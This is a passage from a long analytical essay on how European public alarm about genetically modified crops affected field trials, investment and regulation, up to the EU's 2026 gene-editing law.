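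The $69 billion is easy to misuse in an argument about research, because it measures the value of what farmers could have grown with existing seed and leaves out research that never happened. It also covers every country's ban, whatever the government's motive. Hansen and Wingender say that genetic modification has more economic potential than the varieties they studied, because developers might yet sell GM wheat and rice, or crops with new traits such as drought resistance or better nutrition. But nobody can firmly estimate the value of crops that haven't been developed.

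The estimate may also be too high. If GM crops lower world prices, farmers in countries without them earn less and may spend less on fertiliser. Their yields then fall behind, which inflates the estimated effect of GM seed. Noack and colleagues raise this objection and cite an estimate that GM crops reduced prices by 10% to 20%. Barbosa and colleagues use a preliminary model and find a much smaller fall in prices, about 1.3% across all crops and 3.6% for soya. Their model leaves out animal feed, which is a serious omission for soya. The world as a whole gains in their model, but farm wages in Brazil fall by 2.6%.

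American data give another reason for caution. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded in 2016 that nationwide figures for maize, cotton and soya showed no clear sign that GM seed had made yields grow faster. Hansen and Wingender's result for maize and soya agrees with this. The large gains they report therefore depend on poorer and warmer countries, where the case for GM crops is strongest and where, outside cotton, the fewest farmers have tried them.

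### Weeds, water and forests

The two main kinds of GM crop have had different effects on the environment. Insect-resistant crops, known as Bt crops after the bacterium that supplies the gene, let farmers spray less insecticide. Noack and colleagues cite research from India which found that Bt cotton prevented millions of cases of insecticide poisoning a year among small farmers. In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, farmers with Bt aubergines harvested 50% more and spent 40% less on pesticides than those in the comparison villages. These gains can fade when insects evolve resistance, as the corn rootworm has in the United States, or when other pests move in.

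Herbicide-resistant crops have a worse record. Farmers grow them so they can spray weedkiller over the whole field, and they have used far more of the weedkiller glyphosate since the mid-1990s. Weeds evolved resistance to it, and companies responded with crops that also survive dicamba. Dicamba may be more toxic, and it drifts onto neighbouring fields and damages other farmers' plants. One study that Noack and colleagues cite found that the toxicity of pesticides on American fields fell at first under GM crops and later rose again.

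Some of the most worrying findings come from Brazil. Dias and colleagues (2023), whose work Noack's team reviews, traced glyphosate downstream from areas where farmers had adopted GM soya and found more premature births, more low-weight babies and higher infant mortality. Another group linked the increase in pesticides to childhood cancer. These findings concern pesticide exposure; scientists now broadly regard the direct risk from eating GM crops as negligible.

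The effect on forests is unclear. Higher yields should in theory spare land, yet deforestation in Brazil increased most where GM crops raised productivity most. Cheaper grain may have discouraged farmers elsewhere from clearing land, but Noack and colleagues say nobody has tested this on a global scale. American birds did better overall where farmers grew GM crops, with insect-eating species gaining and plant-eating species losing.

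Nearly all this research compares GM crops with conventional crops farmed in the same industrial way, which Noack and colleagues call a low bar. They also warn against judging the technology by these two traits. Developers had other traits in their laboratories that might have been less harmful to the environment, such as fungus resistance, drought tolerance and better use of nitrogen. Few reached the market, partly because approval for a single trait costs more than $40 million. If alarm contributed to those costs, it helped select the traits people now complain about.

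Expensive approvals also favour large companies. Four firms controlled over half of the world's seed sales in 2020, and they held intellectual property rights to 95% of maize and 84% of soybean varieties. Moss attributes this concentration largely to the industry and its leading firm, and it would have worried opponents of GM crops in any case. But heavy regulation made it harder for public institutes and small companies to compete, which ran against the aims of campaigners who objected to corporate control of seed.

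### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the usual example of a valuable crop that alarm kept from people who needed it. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections. Scientists announced the first version in 2000 and intended the crop for poor farmers in Asia.

In 2014 Zilberman, who also worked on the quality-trait study, and Justus Wesseler published the best-known estimate of what was lost through the delay. They calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over roughly a decade by not introducing Golden Rice. They also calculated that, for the delay to make sense, the government must have thought Golden Rice would cost at least $199 million a year. This second figure measures how strong the perceived objections must have been, though writers sometimes misquote it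 as the cost of the delay.

The estimate of lost life depends on the rice having been ready, but for much of that decade it was not. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one came only in 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported that its leading candidate yielded less, on average, than comparable local varieties, and the breeders had to turn to another. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that such breeding problems explain the delay in those years more than activists do. Strict rules and hostility may still have slowed the breeders' work, so the loss of life due to alarm up to then lies somewhere between zero and the published figure, and nobody has convincingly separated it from the loss due to breeding problems.

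The cause is much clearer for the years since 2021. The Philippines issued a permit for commercial propagation in July 2021, and farmers began to plant the rice. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) says the rice was registered as a variety in 2022. The Court of Appeals revoked the permit on 17 April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government research institute that developed the rice. MASIPAG (a network of farmers and scientists), Greenpeace and others had petitioned the court. The judges cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about effects on the environment and issued a writ that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

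The order told PhilRice to stop field tests as well as commercial propagation and other activities on Golden Rice, and told the University of the Philippines Los Baños to stop the same activities on a Bt aubergine, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*. This aubergine resists the same kind of pest as the aubergine that did so well in the Bangladeshi trial. The court modified its decision on 15 August 2024, and PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn it.

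The ban was still in force in December 2025 and under review by the Supreme Court, according to a US Department of Agriculture report that Manila Bulletin summarised. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentions "Supreme Court rulings" on Golden Rice, but gives no date or outcome and may be referring to the Court of Appeals decisions.

The Philippines allows other GM crops despite the ban. Farmers there grow GM maize on 741,000 hectares. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the government approved another nutritional GM rice, with extra iron and zinc. Its developers expect it to meet 30% to 50% of the iron and zinc needs of small children and of pregnant or breastfeeding women. The rice must still pass registration and nutritional evaluation.

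MASIPAG wants the government to suspend that rice too. The network argues that people are malnourished because of poverty, rising prices and falling real wages, and that GM seed would make small farmers dependent on companies and push them into debt. The objection about companies is weak here, since public institutes developed both kinds of rice. The objection about poverty is stronger, because a family that can afford vegetables, eggs and fish does not need vitamins in its rice, though it may be a long time before every family can afford them.

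### What caution was worth before the evidence was in

Most of the evidence on safety and harvests came after Europe had stopped approving genetically modified crops, so judging that decision only by what people know now is unfair. Delay is valuable if it gives people time to learn about a risk of irreversible harm. An example with invented numbers shows the limits of this argument.

Suppose a crop would bring benefits worth 10 a year for 20 years, with a 10% chance of lasting damage worth 500. Releasing it at once has an expected value of 200 − 50 = 150. If two years of tests would show for certain whether the crop is harmful, and it is released only if safe, the expected value is 0.9 × 180 = 162, so waiting is better. If the tests take five years, the expected value falls to 0.9 × 150 = 135, which is worse than releasing the crop at once. If two years of tests provide no information and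 the crop is then released anyway, the expected value is 180 − 50 = 130, so the delay loses 20.

Europe's caution produced some information, notably from EU-funded safety studies that found no evidence of extra risk from GM organisms. Shoppers worried most about food, so the delay probably stopped being useful for addressing their main fear long before the refusals ended.

The harms that did appear, resistant weeds and weedkiller in Brazilian rivers, came from years of planting over millions of hectares, and no greenhouse study or small trial would have revealed them. Europeans could learn about them from the Americas without running the risk themselves. Waiting has this advantage only if somebody else goes first.

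Europeans also lost little by waiting. They grow little cotton, and Hansen and Wingender find no gain in yields from the other three crops in rich countries with cool climates, only cheaper pest and weed control. African farmers had much more to gain from the same seed, and some of their governments turned it down to protect sales to Europe.

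## Was public alarm the cause?

Public alarm was probably the main reason developers stopped testing GM crops in Europe. Its effect was mostly indirect: it led governments to stop approving the crops and supermarkets to stop buying them. Comparisons with medicine, Spain and the United States weaken several rival explanations, such as a worldwide shortage of promising projects. They do not show how much research would have declined if the public had been just as alarmed but the approval procedure had been quicker and more predictable.

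### From worry to a research budget

A company weighs what a new crop will cost against what it is likely to earn. Alarm lowers the expected earnings if shops refuse the crop, and it lowers the chance of approval if ministers fear their voters. Late approval also makes a crop worth less, because the company waits longer for income and has fewer years of patent protection left. Universities and public institutes depend less on sales, but they are more exposed to protesters who destroy trials, funding bodies that want to avoid controversy, and students and scientists who choose less contentious subjects.

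An example shows how much the commercial channels can matter. Graff and his colleagues put about 70% of the cost of developing a trait in the later stages. Suppose that a trait costs $75 million, with $22.5 million spent early and $52.5 million late, and that approval would bring sales worth $150 million. The sales figure is an assumption, and it is a present value, meaning that it already allows for the normal wait until the money arrives. At each stage the company can calculate:

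expected net value = (chance of approval × value of sales) − (costs still to come)

Before the project starts, the company has yet to spend any of the $75 million, so the chance of approval must be at least 75 ÷ 150, or 50%, for the project to be worth starting. Once the company has spent the first $22.5 million, it can't get that money back, so only the remaining $52.5 million counts, and a 35% chance of approval is enough to make finishing worthwhile. The table uses a discount rate of 10% a year for delays, so $110 next year counts the same as $100 now.

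| Situation | Chance of approval | Value of sales | Expected net value at the start | Expected net value after the early stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 90% | $150 million | $60 million | $82.5 million |
| Sales begin one year late | 90% | $136 million | $48 million | $70 million |
| Sales begin five years late | 90% | $93 million | $9 million | $31 million |
| Half the market refuses the crop | 90% | $75 million | −$7.5 million | $15 million |
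| Approval becomes doubtful | 40% | $150 million | −$15 million | $7.5 million |

A five-year delay removes 85% of the expected gain, even without a ban. In the last two rows, the company would finish a project it had already begun but would not start a new one. Delay therefore stops new projects before it stops existing ones, and projects that never start would not appear in a trial register or a survey of cancellations.

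Several problems together can also end a project already under way. A five-year delay combined with the loss of half the market reduces the value of sales to $47 million, less than the cost of the late stage alone. Most of the companies in the Commission's 2002 survey had cancelled at least one project. If they reasoned like the company in the example, many probably expected more than one of these problems, though some projects will have failed for scientific reasons.

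The example is much simpler than a real decision. It assumes that the plant works, that the company pays the full cost even if regulators refuse the crop, and that the company learns nothing about its chances along the way. It does not discount the costs, although companies spread them over many years. It also treats approval as a single event, but a crop that Europe rejects may still sell in Brazil.

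Estimates for real crops suggest that the example's treatment of delay is reasonable. Brookes and Smyth (2024), in *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies*, cite a calculation that a one-year delay cut the net present value of an insect-resistant rice and a virus-resistant tomato by 12% to 36%. In the example, a one-year delay cuts it by about 20%. They also cite research in which Smyth and others concluded that companies suspend further investment when regulators take more than six years to decide. A six-year delay, about as long as the EU's halt on approvals, would reduce the expected gain in the example to about $1 million. The close match with the six-year threshold is partly luck, since the example's sales figure is invented.

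### What a trait costs in practice

Industry estimates of the cost are higher than $75 million. A consultancy's 2011 survey of six large developers, including Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF, found that a new trait cost $136 million on average and took 13.1 years from the start of the project to launch, according to ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011). About half of the money went on development and roughly a quarter each on discovery and regulation, according to UC Weed Science, a University of California blog. Development and regulation therefore made up about three quarters of the cost, close to the late-stage share that Graff's team used.

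A 2022 update put the cost at $115 million and the time at 16.5 years. AgbioInvestor, the consultancy behind the update, considers the longer wait more important than the lower cost in its *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration*. The arithmetic supports this view, since the cost fell by 15%, but at a discount rate of 10% the extra 3.4 years reduce the present value of later sales by more than a quarter. Regulation's share of the cost also rose, from about a quarter to 37.6%.

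If sales in the example stayed at $150 million and the cost were $136 million, the project would need a 91% chance of approval to be worth starting. But the 2011 figures cover crops that developers could grow in two countries and export to at least five others, and such crops may earn far more than $150 million. The figures also come from companies that wanted lighter regulation, and the industry association CropLife International commissioned both studies.

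Some developers need less money. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* describes two non-profit institutions that planned a disease-resistant potato for poor farmers in a developing country, at an estimated cost of $1.3 million to $1.5 million over eight or nine years. The same review puts the cost of EU approval for one GM variety at €10 million to €20 million. A public institute that could afford to develop such a potato might therefore be unable to pay for its approval in the EU.

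### Destroyed trials

Marcel Kuntz, a French plant scientist and a fierce critic of the activists, has documented attacks on field trials. In *The GMO case in France* (2014), he dates the first attack in France to 17 June 1997, when environmental activists and members of a small farmers' union destroyed a Monsanto rapeseed trial. Activists began to attack public research in June 1999. They destroyed rapeseed trials run by INRA, the farm research institute, and rice that another public institute was growing in a closed glasshouse.

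In 2001 a Paris court ordered the agriculture ministry to list the municipalities where developers had run trials the year before. The authorities then regularly published trial locations, which Kuntz thinks made the attacks easier. He counts 25 destroyed trials in France in the summer of 2003. Times Higher Education's *French researchers call for an end to GM crop sabotage* (2003) gives the number as 19 and reports that 1,500 researchers signed a petition for better protection.

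By July 2010 Kuntz had listed more than 70 acts of vandalism against academic or government research on GM organisms in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, according to ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010). Most of the targets were field tests of safety. For comparison, universities and public institutes filed roughly 270 trial notifications across the EU between 1991 and 2001. The two counts cover different years and countries, but they suggest that public research teams had good reason to expect vandalism.

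His list does not give a total cost. The most detailed figures are for a set of Swiss trials of mildew-resistant GM wheat between 2008 and 2010. Swiss voters had imposed a moratorium on growing GM crops commercially but exempted research. *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials* (Bernauer, Tribaldos and colleagues, 2011) uses the accounts to calculate what the researchers and authorities spent beyond the research itself.

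| Extra spending | Per euro of research | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Security | €0.78 | Threat of vandalism |
| Biosafety, such as nets and tests for stray pollen | €0.31 | Regulation |
| Official supervision | €0.17 | Regulation |
| Total | €1.26 | – |

At first, the main site had a single fence, video cameras and a guard at night and at weekends. In June 2008 activists broke in and damaged a major part of the trial, which would have cost about €183,000 to set up again. The organisers then added a double fence with barbed wire and a motion sensor, and hired a guard with a trained dog around the clock. The €1.26 figure excludes the damage from the attack.

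These accounts come unusually close to separating the cost of public opposition from the cost of the rules. Security made up 62% of the extra spending. Opposition may account for a larger share, because officials also spent much of their time answering petitions and a lawsuit. But the figures cover only two sites in one small country, and the rules may have been a response to public worry. Bernauer and colleagues concluded that further Swiss trials were unlikely unless protected sites reduced the costs.

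Dialogue with opponents did not always protect trials either. At Colmar in eastern France, INRA let a group that included opponents of GM crops help oversee a trial of virus-resistant grapevines. In August 2010, 65 activists uprooted the vines, according to *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*. This was the second attack on the trial, and INRA abandoned the research. In May 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 of the activists, ruling that the government had made an obvious error in authorising the trial.

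Vandalism is a weak explanation for the fall in company trials after 1998, because even a heavily guarded trial costs little compared with the $100 million or more that a large company spends on a trait. But a security bill nearly as large as the research budget can prevent a public institute with a fixed grant from running a trial. According to Farming Monthly, German institutions that ran trials said in 2010 that the attacks were already harming the country as a place for research, and that the number of trials had fallen from 80 in 2007 to 16. The 80 were probably sites rather than notifications, since developers filed only 111 notifications in the whole EU in 2007. German politicians were also turning against the crops, so the attacks may not explain the whole fall.

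### Funders, officials and careers

Research can lose public funding even where no law forbids it. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024) quotes another publication's assessment that Italy's national debate made it politically awkward to support GM crops, and that public and private funding for biotech products gradually fell to zero. The paper's own survey found 66 countries that permit field trials of GM or gene-edited crops, but only 41 with any under way. Some of the other 25 may lack the scientists or the money.

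France looks like a clear case of a chilling effect, though officials also contributed to it. French law does not prohibit field trials, but nobody has applied to run one since the last trial ended in 2013, according to an agriculture ministry report that Ricroch and colleagues cite. They add that French researchers and companies have had to take their trials to countries such as Britain and Argentina. INRA had asked to extend that last trial, an experiment with GM poplars, but the minister let the permit run out without answering. Later applicants could reasonably expect the same treatment. Kuntz, who describes this episode, also co-wrote the worldwide study.

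*The history of GM crops in Italy* reports that fear of protests blocked field trials in the Netherlands, even though the government considered GM crops important to the economy. This is stronger evidence that alarm can stop research without government action against it, though it does not show how many trials were blocked.

There is much less evidence that scientists left or avoided the field, beyond the impressions of British professors such as Anthony Trewavas. In *How to eat an idea*, a scientist at Rothamsted Research recalls seeing activists wreck GM trials there in the late 1990s, and says it was disturbing when a campaign threatened to "decontaminate" a wheat trial in 2012. The account shows the strain on researchers, but this scientist stayed in the field and Rothamsted ran the trial.

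### Medicine under the same public

Agriculture and food accounted for about 15% of new EU biotechnology firms in 1995 and less than 5% in 2000, while the share of firms developing medicines rose from 35% to over 50%. *Is Intellectual Property Right Legislation Constraining the Agrifood Biotechnology Sector* (Fernández Díez and Corripio Gil-Delgado, 2003) takes these figures from the European Commission. They suggest that Europe had not become a bad place for biotechnology in general, since that should have hurt medical firms as well.

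Both kinds of firm dealt with the same European public and could recruit from the same universities. The same patent directive applied to both, and Fernández Díez and Corripio Gil-Delgado conclude that patent law was not the main regulatory problem for crop firms. One of the main differences was the public's attitude toward their products, as Europeans welcomed medical uses and opposed GM food.

The two industries differed in other ways too. Medicines have their own approval system and can sell at high prices, and a sick patient may have no alternative. The shares could also be misleading. If a boom in medicine had tripled the yearly number of new biotechnology firms, agriculture's share would have fallen from 15% to 5% even if the number of new crop firms had stayed the same. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that Europe had a general problem with biotechnology, but it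 can't show how much of the difference was due to alarm.

National attitudes also varied with what the technology was used for. Jasanoff (2008), a Harvard scholar of science and society, describes Britain as the most permissive of the large European countries on cloning and embryo research but more hostile than the rest of Europe to GM crops. Germany and Italy were wary of both. In the 1999 polls, however, British opposition to GM food was only at the EU average. Britain's combination of views makes it hard to blame the decline in crop research on a general dislike of genetics.

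### Spain under the same law

Spain is a useful comparison because the same EU directives applied there as in France and Germany. Its public was less worried, and its government let farmers grow insect-resistant maize from 1998. They planted 20,000 to 25,000 hectares a year until 2002. Menrad notes that this area would not have reflected full demand, because Syngenta had agreed to limit seed supply until the EU's moratorium ended.

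In the first five months of 2012, 30 of the EU's 41 trial notifications were in Spain. EU law alone would hardly have led to such a concentration in one country. Local acceptance, or at least a local government willing to approve trials, clearly influenced where companies ran them.

But developers may have run some of their trials in Spain to avoid France or Germany, in which case the comparison exaggerates the effect of alarm on the EU total. Spain was also an obvious place to test maize, because its farmers were already planting a GM variety.

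From 2014 to 2018, developers filed only about 10 notifications a year in the whole EU, so Spain must have lost most of its trials as well. Ricroch and colleagues report that Spain still permits trials but receives few applications, which they attribute to a lack of interest in developing GM crops suited to Spanish conditions. Favorable policy in one country could attract trials for a while, but it did not give developers access to the rest of the European market.

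Comparing countries that share a law can also miss part of the effect of alarm. If alarm elsewhere in Europe blocked EU approvals, it blocked them for Spain too. A comparison between Spain and France would leave out that part of the effect, which may have been the largest.

### The United States without the halt

American field trials held roughly steady while EU notifications fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001. This contrast is the best evidence against a worldwide cause, such as a lack of useful genes, low crop prices or the stock-market crash of 2000. Mergers are also a less convincing explanation, because many of the same companies worked on both continents. Monsanto, DuPont and Bayer accounted for 48% of American trials up to 2002.

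The comparison cannot show which European difference mattered. Europe had more public alarm, but it also had a few powerful supermarket chains and an approval procedure with more vetoes. Any of these might have reduced trials, and all three may have been necessary for a fall of that size.

Events in Europe also affected the United States. A company that moved a trial from Germany to North Carolina lowered the European count and raised the American one, which makes the gap between them larger than the loss of research. But American developers dropped some crops because they could not sell them to Europeans, which makes the gap smaller.

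The mix of American trials shows how hard it is to know which effect was larger. Menrad reports that the share involving quality traits for food and industry fell from around 30% in 1995 to 17% in 2001, and that the share fell in the EU as well. European alarm may have discouraged such projects on both continents, or the projects may have had technical and commercial problems everywhere. The fall in America began while the EU was still approving crops, so European alarm is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

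### Strict rules and unclear rules

Developers most often cited unclear rules and uncertain sales when researchers asked why they had cancelled projects. Companies also complained of a "constantly changing regulatory environment", according to Menrad. They found the procedures slow, bureaucratic and expensive, and criticised politicians for intervening repeatedly without making a clear decision.

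Menrad argues that strictness was not the real problem. He cites studies of organic farming and of functional foods, which have an added health benefit, and concludes that strict rules can help innovation if they are clear. A company can plan for tests it knows it must pass, and an approval that is hard to get may reassure customers.

The earlier investment example shows why clarity can be worth so much. Suppose that regulators approve only 40% of crops. If the company must spend the whole $75 million before it gets an answer, the project has an expected net value of −$15 million and never starts. Now suppose that regulators are just as strict but give a binding answer after the early stage. The company risks only $22.5 million. In the 40% of cases where the answer is yes, it spends another $52.5 million and earns $150 million:

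0.4 × (150 − 52.5) − 22.5 = $16.5 million

The project is now worth starting, even though regulators still reject six crops in ten. No real regulator could promise approval before seeing all the safety data, but one that stated its requirements early and kept to them would give developers some of that assurance.

French policy on GM maize changed repeatedly. In February 1997 Prime Minister Alain Juppé refused to let farmers grow a GM maize that France itself had recommended for EU approval, and the chairman of the official risk assessment commission resigned the next day. A new government permitted the maize that November. France's highest administrative court suspended the permission in September 1998, then upheld it in November 2000. France banned another GM maize in 2008. The court annulled bans on it in 2011 and 2013, but the government renewed them each time. A company planning a ten-year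 project in these years could not have known which decision would apply when the project ended.

Alarm appears to explain many of these reversals. Kuntz traces the politicians' caution to the scandal over HIV-contaminated blood, for which a former prime minister and two other ministers stood trial. After that, he writes, politicians would not risk their careers over any technological danger in the news. He also reports that, the summer before the 2008 ban, environmental groups secured a promise of it in return for joining a national debate on the environment. This is a critic's account of other people's motives, but the court rulings and bans are on record.

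Other scholars see the same connection at the European level. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* attributes the EU's strict authorisation system to perceived consumer scepticism and effective lobbying by environmental groups. Fernández Díez and Corripio Gil-Delgado (2003), in *Regulatory Factors Affecting the Agri-Food Biotechnology Sector in the European Union*, likewise describe the EU's tighter measures as a response to its citizens' demands. If they are right, public alarm was an indirect cause of the project cancellations that managers blamed on unclear law.

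However, alarm did not create every weakness in the rules. The EU passed its first directive on releasing GM organisms in 1990, when biotechnology was still fairly popular, and people were already criticising it before the crisis. European regulators could also be slow with products that caused much less public concern. Brookes and Smyth cite a study of new food ingredients, which took an average of 36 months to approve in the EU and typically 12 to 18 months in many other countries. The longer wait reduced a company's expected annual return from 16–26% to 7–13%. Many companies look for at least 15%, so the delay alone could make Europe unattractive.

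How regulators classify a plant can also change its cost. Brookes and Smyth report an estimate that a gene-edited crop would cost $24.5 million and take 14 years if regulated as a GM crop, but $10.5 million and five years if regulated as a conventional one. The stricter rules would hold back research even if the public were no longer worried.

### Fear or indifference

Supermarkets went to the trouble of replacing GM ingredients because some customers objected, rather than because demand was weak. Companies often abandon products that people don't want, even if nobody fears them, and early GM crops offered shoppers nothing new. But indifferent shoppers would have kept buying the same biscuits made with GM soya, since the taste and price had hardly changed.

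French farmers were also interested in GM maize. They planted about 490 hectares in 2005 and 21,200 hectares in 2007, although they had no buyers in France and sold the grain to Spanish livestock producers. The government's ban ended this growth in 2008. These figures measure adoption, not research, and the area was small, but they suggest that a developer could have found customers among French farmers if the government and the food trade had allowed it.

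### What a controlled study would need

None of the studies behind these comparisons isolates the effect of alarm with a proper comparison group. Menrad compares regions that differed in many ways, and the 2002 survey had no comparison group. Bernauer and colleagues explain that rigorously estimating the extra costs would require identical trials in two settings, one with Swiss levels of regulation and opposition and one with neither, which is impossible.

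A better study, similar to Galasso and Luo's work on radiation scanners, could follow the same companies before and after 1998 and compare their projects on food crops for export to Europe with their projects on cotton, which is used mostly for clothing. If the food projects fell much further, worldwide costs, mergers and the state of the science would be poor explanations. It would still be hard to separate the causes within Europe, because the supermarkets' withdrawal, the halt on approvals and the sharpest rise in opposition all came between 1996 and 1999 and reinforced one another.

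## Did research recover when the alarm faded?

Worry about GM food seems to have eased in Europe during the 2010s, but developers did not go back to testing the older kinds of GM crop outdoors. They have, however, registered about 100 trials of gene-edited plants in Europe since 2016, many of them in Britain. England relaxed its law on these plants in 2023. The EU has now relaxed its own law, but the change covers only some edited plants and takes effect in July 2028.

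### Opinion since 2010

The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses GM crops for the EU, commissioned polls on food risks in 2010, 2019, 2022 and 2025. In 2010, 66% of respondents were worried about GM ingredients, and in 2019, 27% were. ISAAA's *2019 Eurobarometer Reveals Most Europeans Hardly Care About GMOs* stresses that concern fell in every member state. GMWatch replied that people who read the poll this way were deluding themselves.

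The two figures are not comparable, because the question changed. In 2010 interviewers asked how worried people were about each risk, so people could say they were worried about all of them. The later polls asked which of 15 topics people had heard of and let them pick up to five that concerned them most. With that limit, even pesticide residues, the most common concern in 2025, reached only 39%, according to Eurobarometer's *Food safety in the EU* (2025).

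Rankings are a better guide, although the list of risks changed too. GM ingredients ranked fourth in 2010, eighth in 2019 and ninth in 2025, when 25% chose them. They were the top concern only in Bulgaria. In 2025, interviewers also asked people to describe their food worries in their own words before showing them the list, and only 6% mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology. So concern about GM food has probably fallen, but by much less than the drop from 66% to 27% suggests, and most of the change came before 2019.

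Gene editing worries fewer people, partly because fewer know about it. The share who chose it as a concern rose from 4% in 2019 to 9% in 2025, while the share who had heard of it rose from 22% to 37%. Among those who had heard of it, concern rose from roughly 18% to 24%. Among people who knew of at least 13 of the 15 topics, 15% chose it. Opinion could therefore still turn against gene editing once edited food is in the shops.

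Trials of GM crops did not follow opinion. Their second collapse, after 2010, came while GM food was slipping down the list of worries, so rising public worry can't explain it. Developers still file very few applications for the older kind of GM plant, according to Testbiotech's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026). (Testbiotech is a German group critical of genetic engineering.)

### Why the trials stayed away

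The earlier example of the $75 million trait helps to explain why research can stay depressed after alarm fades. The company needed a 50% chance of approval to start the project but only 35% to finish it. Suppose alarm cuts the chance from 90% to 30%, and the company gives up. Years later the chance recovers to 45%. That would have been enough to continue the old project, but the team has dispersed and the company would have to pay for the early work again, so it does not restart.

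Companies that have built laboratories elsewhere, as BASF did, have even less reason to return. Germany's last trials ended in 2017, which Ricroch and colleagues attribute to a government strongly opposed to the crops rather than to any change in the rules. The French seed company Florimond Desprez worked with an Argentine partner to develop a drought-resistant GM wheat. Several countries outside the EU have approved it for growing, but it is not on sale in Europe.

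It is less clear what happened to public research groups. Ricroch and colleagues looked at 33 papers that mentioned field trials of edited plants and found no general sign that European laboratories had moved their trials to more permissive countries. They suggest that most had run no trials or had not yet published the results. The sample is small, but the explanation fits the case of France, where scientists who began their careers after the last GM trial ended in 2013 have had no chance to run one at home.

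Supermarkets that have already replaced their GM ingredients also gain almost nothing by bringing them back, and the first to try would attract campaigners. They would switch back only if customers wanted GM products, and worrying less about those products doesn't make customers want them.

Laws may be the hardest thing to reverse. A new EU law needs a qualified majority of governments, as crop approvals did, but also a proposal from the Commission and the consent of Parliament. This can take a long time, as with gene editing.

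### The 2018 ruling

Under EU law, whether a plant counts as genetically modified depends mainly on how the developer made it, and much less on its traits. *The Legal Framework*, from Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences, points out that a plant with a few edited letters of DNA and no added gene is usually indistinguishable from a conventionally bred one. Some member states had therefore let researchers test edited plants without applying the GM rules.

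In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM rules covered edited plants. Researchers then had to cancel their trials of these plants or bring the trials under the rules, according to a Commission report that Meunier (2026) cites in *Since 2018, the EU has been able to regulate GMOs/NGTs*. Meunier, writing for the French news site Inf'OGM, takes this as a sign that the EU can regulate edited plants. The report's account is also direct evidence that the ruling ended some research.

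Alarm about gene editing is unlikely to have caused the court's ruling, since only 4% of people chose it as a concern the following year. The court was interpreting a 2001 directive, which governments had made strict because of alarm about earlier crops. But a 1990 directive, written before that alarm, already regulated plants by the method used to make them, so public alarm better explains why the rules were strict than why they covered edited plants.

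Undoing the ruling took most of a decade. The Council asked for a study in November 2019. The Commission published it in April 2021 and proposed a new law in July 2023. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a deal in December 2025, and the Council adopted its position on 21 April 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Adoption of Legislative Acts Following the European Parliament's Second Reading* (2026) records that Parliament approved that text without amendments on 17 June. The Cypriot and Hungarian parliaments had objected that the EU was legislating on something member states should decide.

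The law applies from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the ruling, while the de facto moratorium on the older crops lasted about six years.

### The two categories of edited plant

The new law covers plants made by changing a plant's own genes at chosen places or by adding genes from a species it could cross with naturally. It divides these plants into two categories, described in the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* and a European Parliament summary.

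| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | Limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced | More extensive changes, or an excluded trait |
| Before sale | Official check that the plant qualifies | GM risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labelling | Seed bags | Full GM labelling and tracing |
| National bans on growing | No GM opt-out | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden |

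For the category 1 check, the developer must submit scientific evidence linking the genetic change to the intended trait and declare any relevant patents. The plant then goes into a public database, and the law treats it much like a conventional variety. Authorities can still take emergency measures if a plant seems likely to cause serious harm. Organic growers may not use category 1 plants, but unavoidable traces in their crops don't break the rules.

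A plant that tolerates a weedkiller or produces a substance known to kill insects falls into category 2, however small the edit. These were the main traits of the GM crops that Europeans rejected in the 1990s. Crops with genes from unrelated species stay fully under the old rules, as do edited farm animals and microorganisms, a gap that Regnault-Roger and colleagues count among the law's remaining limits. Ricroch and colleagues found that all the edited plants in recent EU trials would fall into category 1. They suspect that laboratories are avoiding plants that would be hard to bring to market. If so, the old rules are still shaping research.

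Supermarkets could also find it harder to keep out food from Category 1 plants. The food needs no GM label, so a shop that wanted to avoid it would have to trace the ingredients back to the seed.

Until July 2028 the existing GM rules apply to every edited plant. The European Commission is still writing the detailed requirements, including what information developers must submit for the category 1 check, so a company planning a product today knows the law in outline but not the exact tests. The Commission invited comments until 28 September 2026, according to its page on the new rules.

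### What breeders and opponents say

The German seed company KWS was developing gene-edited plants before the law passed. Its head of research, Thomas Ehrhardt, says in the company's *Genome editing* (2026) that KWS began investing in anticipation of the law, which now gives it "planning security". This supports the earlier finding that developers value clear rules. But Ehrhardt regrets that the law excludes weedkiller tolerance and some forms of insect resistance, which he says bring farmers major productivity gains in other markets.

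KWS's first field trials are in England, where it is testing oilseed rape after switching off genes that make the plant easier for the cabbage stem flea beetle to attack. In the greenhouse, the beetles damaged the edited plants much less than ordinary ones. Anja Matzk, KWS's head of regulatory affairs, expects gene editing to shorten the time needed to develop a variety by 20% to 30%, depending on the crop.

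KWS says it can begin testing edited plants in EU fields in autumn 2028 at the earliest. The old rules already permit trials with official consent, so the company evidently prefers to wait for the new rules or to work in England. After the trials, approval of a new variety can take up to three more years. A plant that began EU trials in autumn 2028, spent three seasons in them and then waited the full three years for approval would reach farmers in about 2034.

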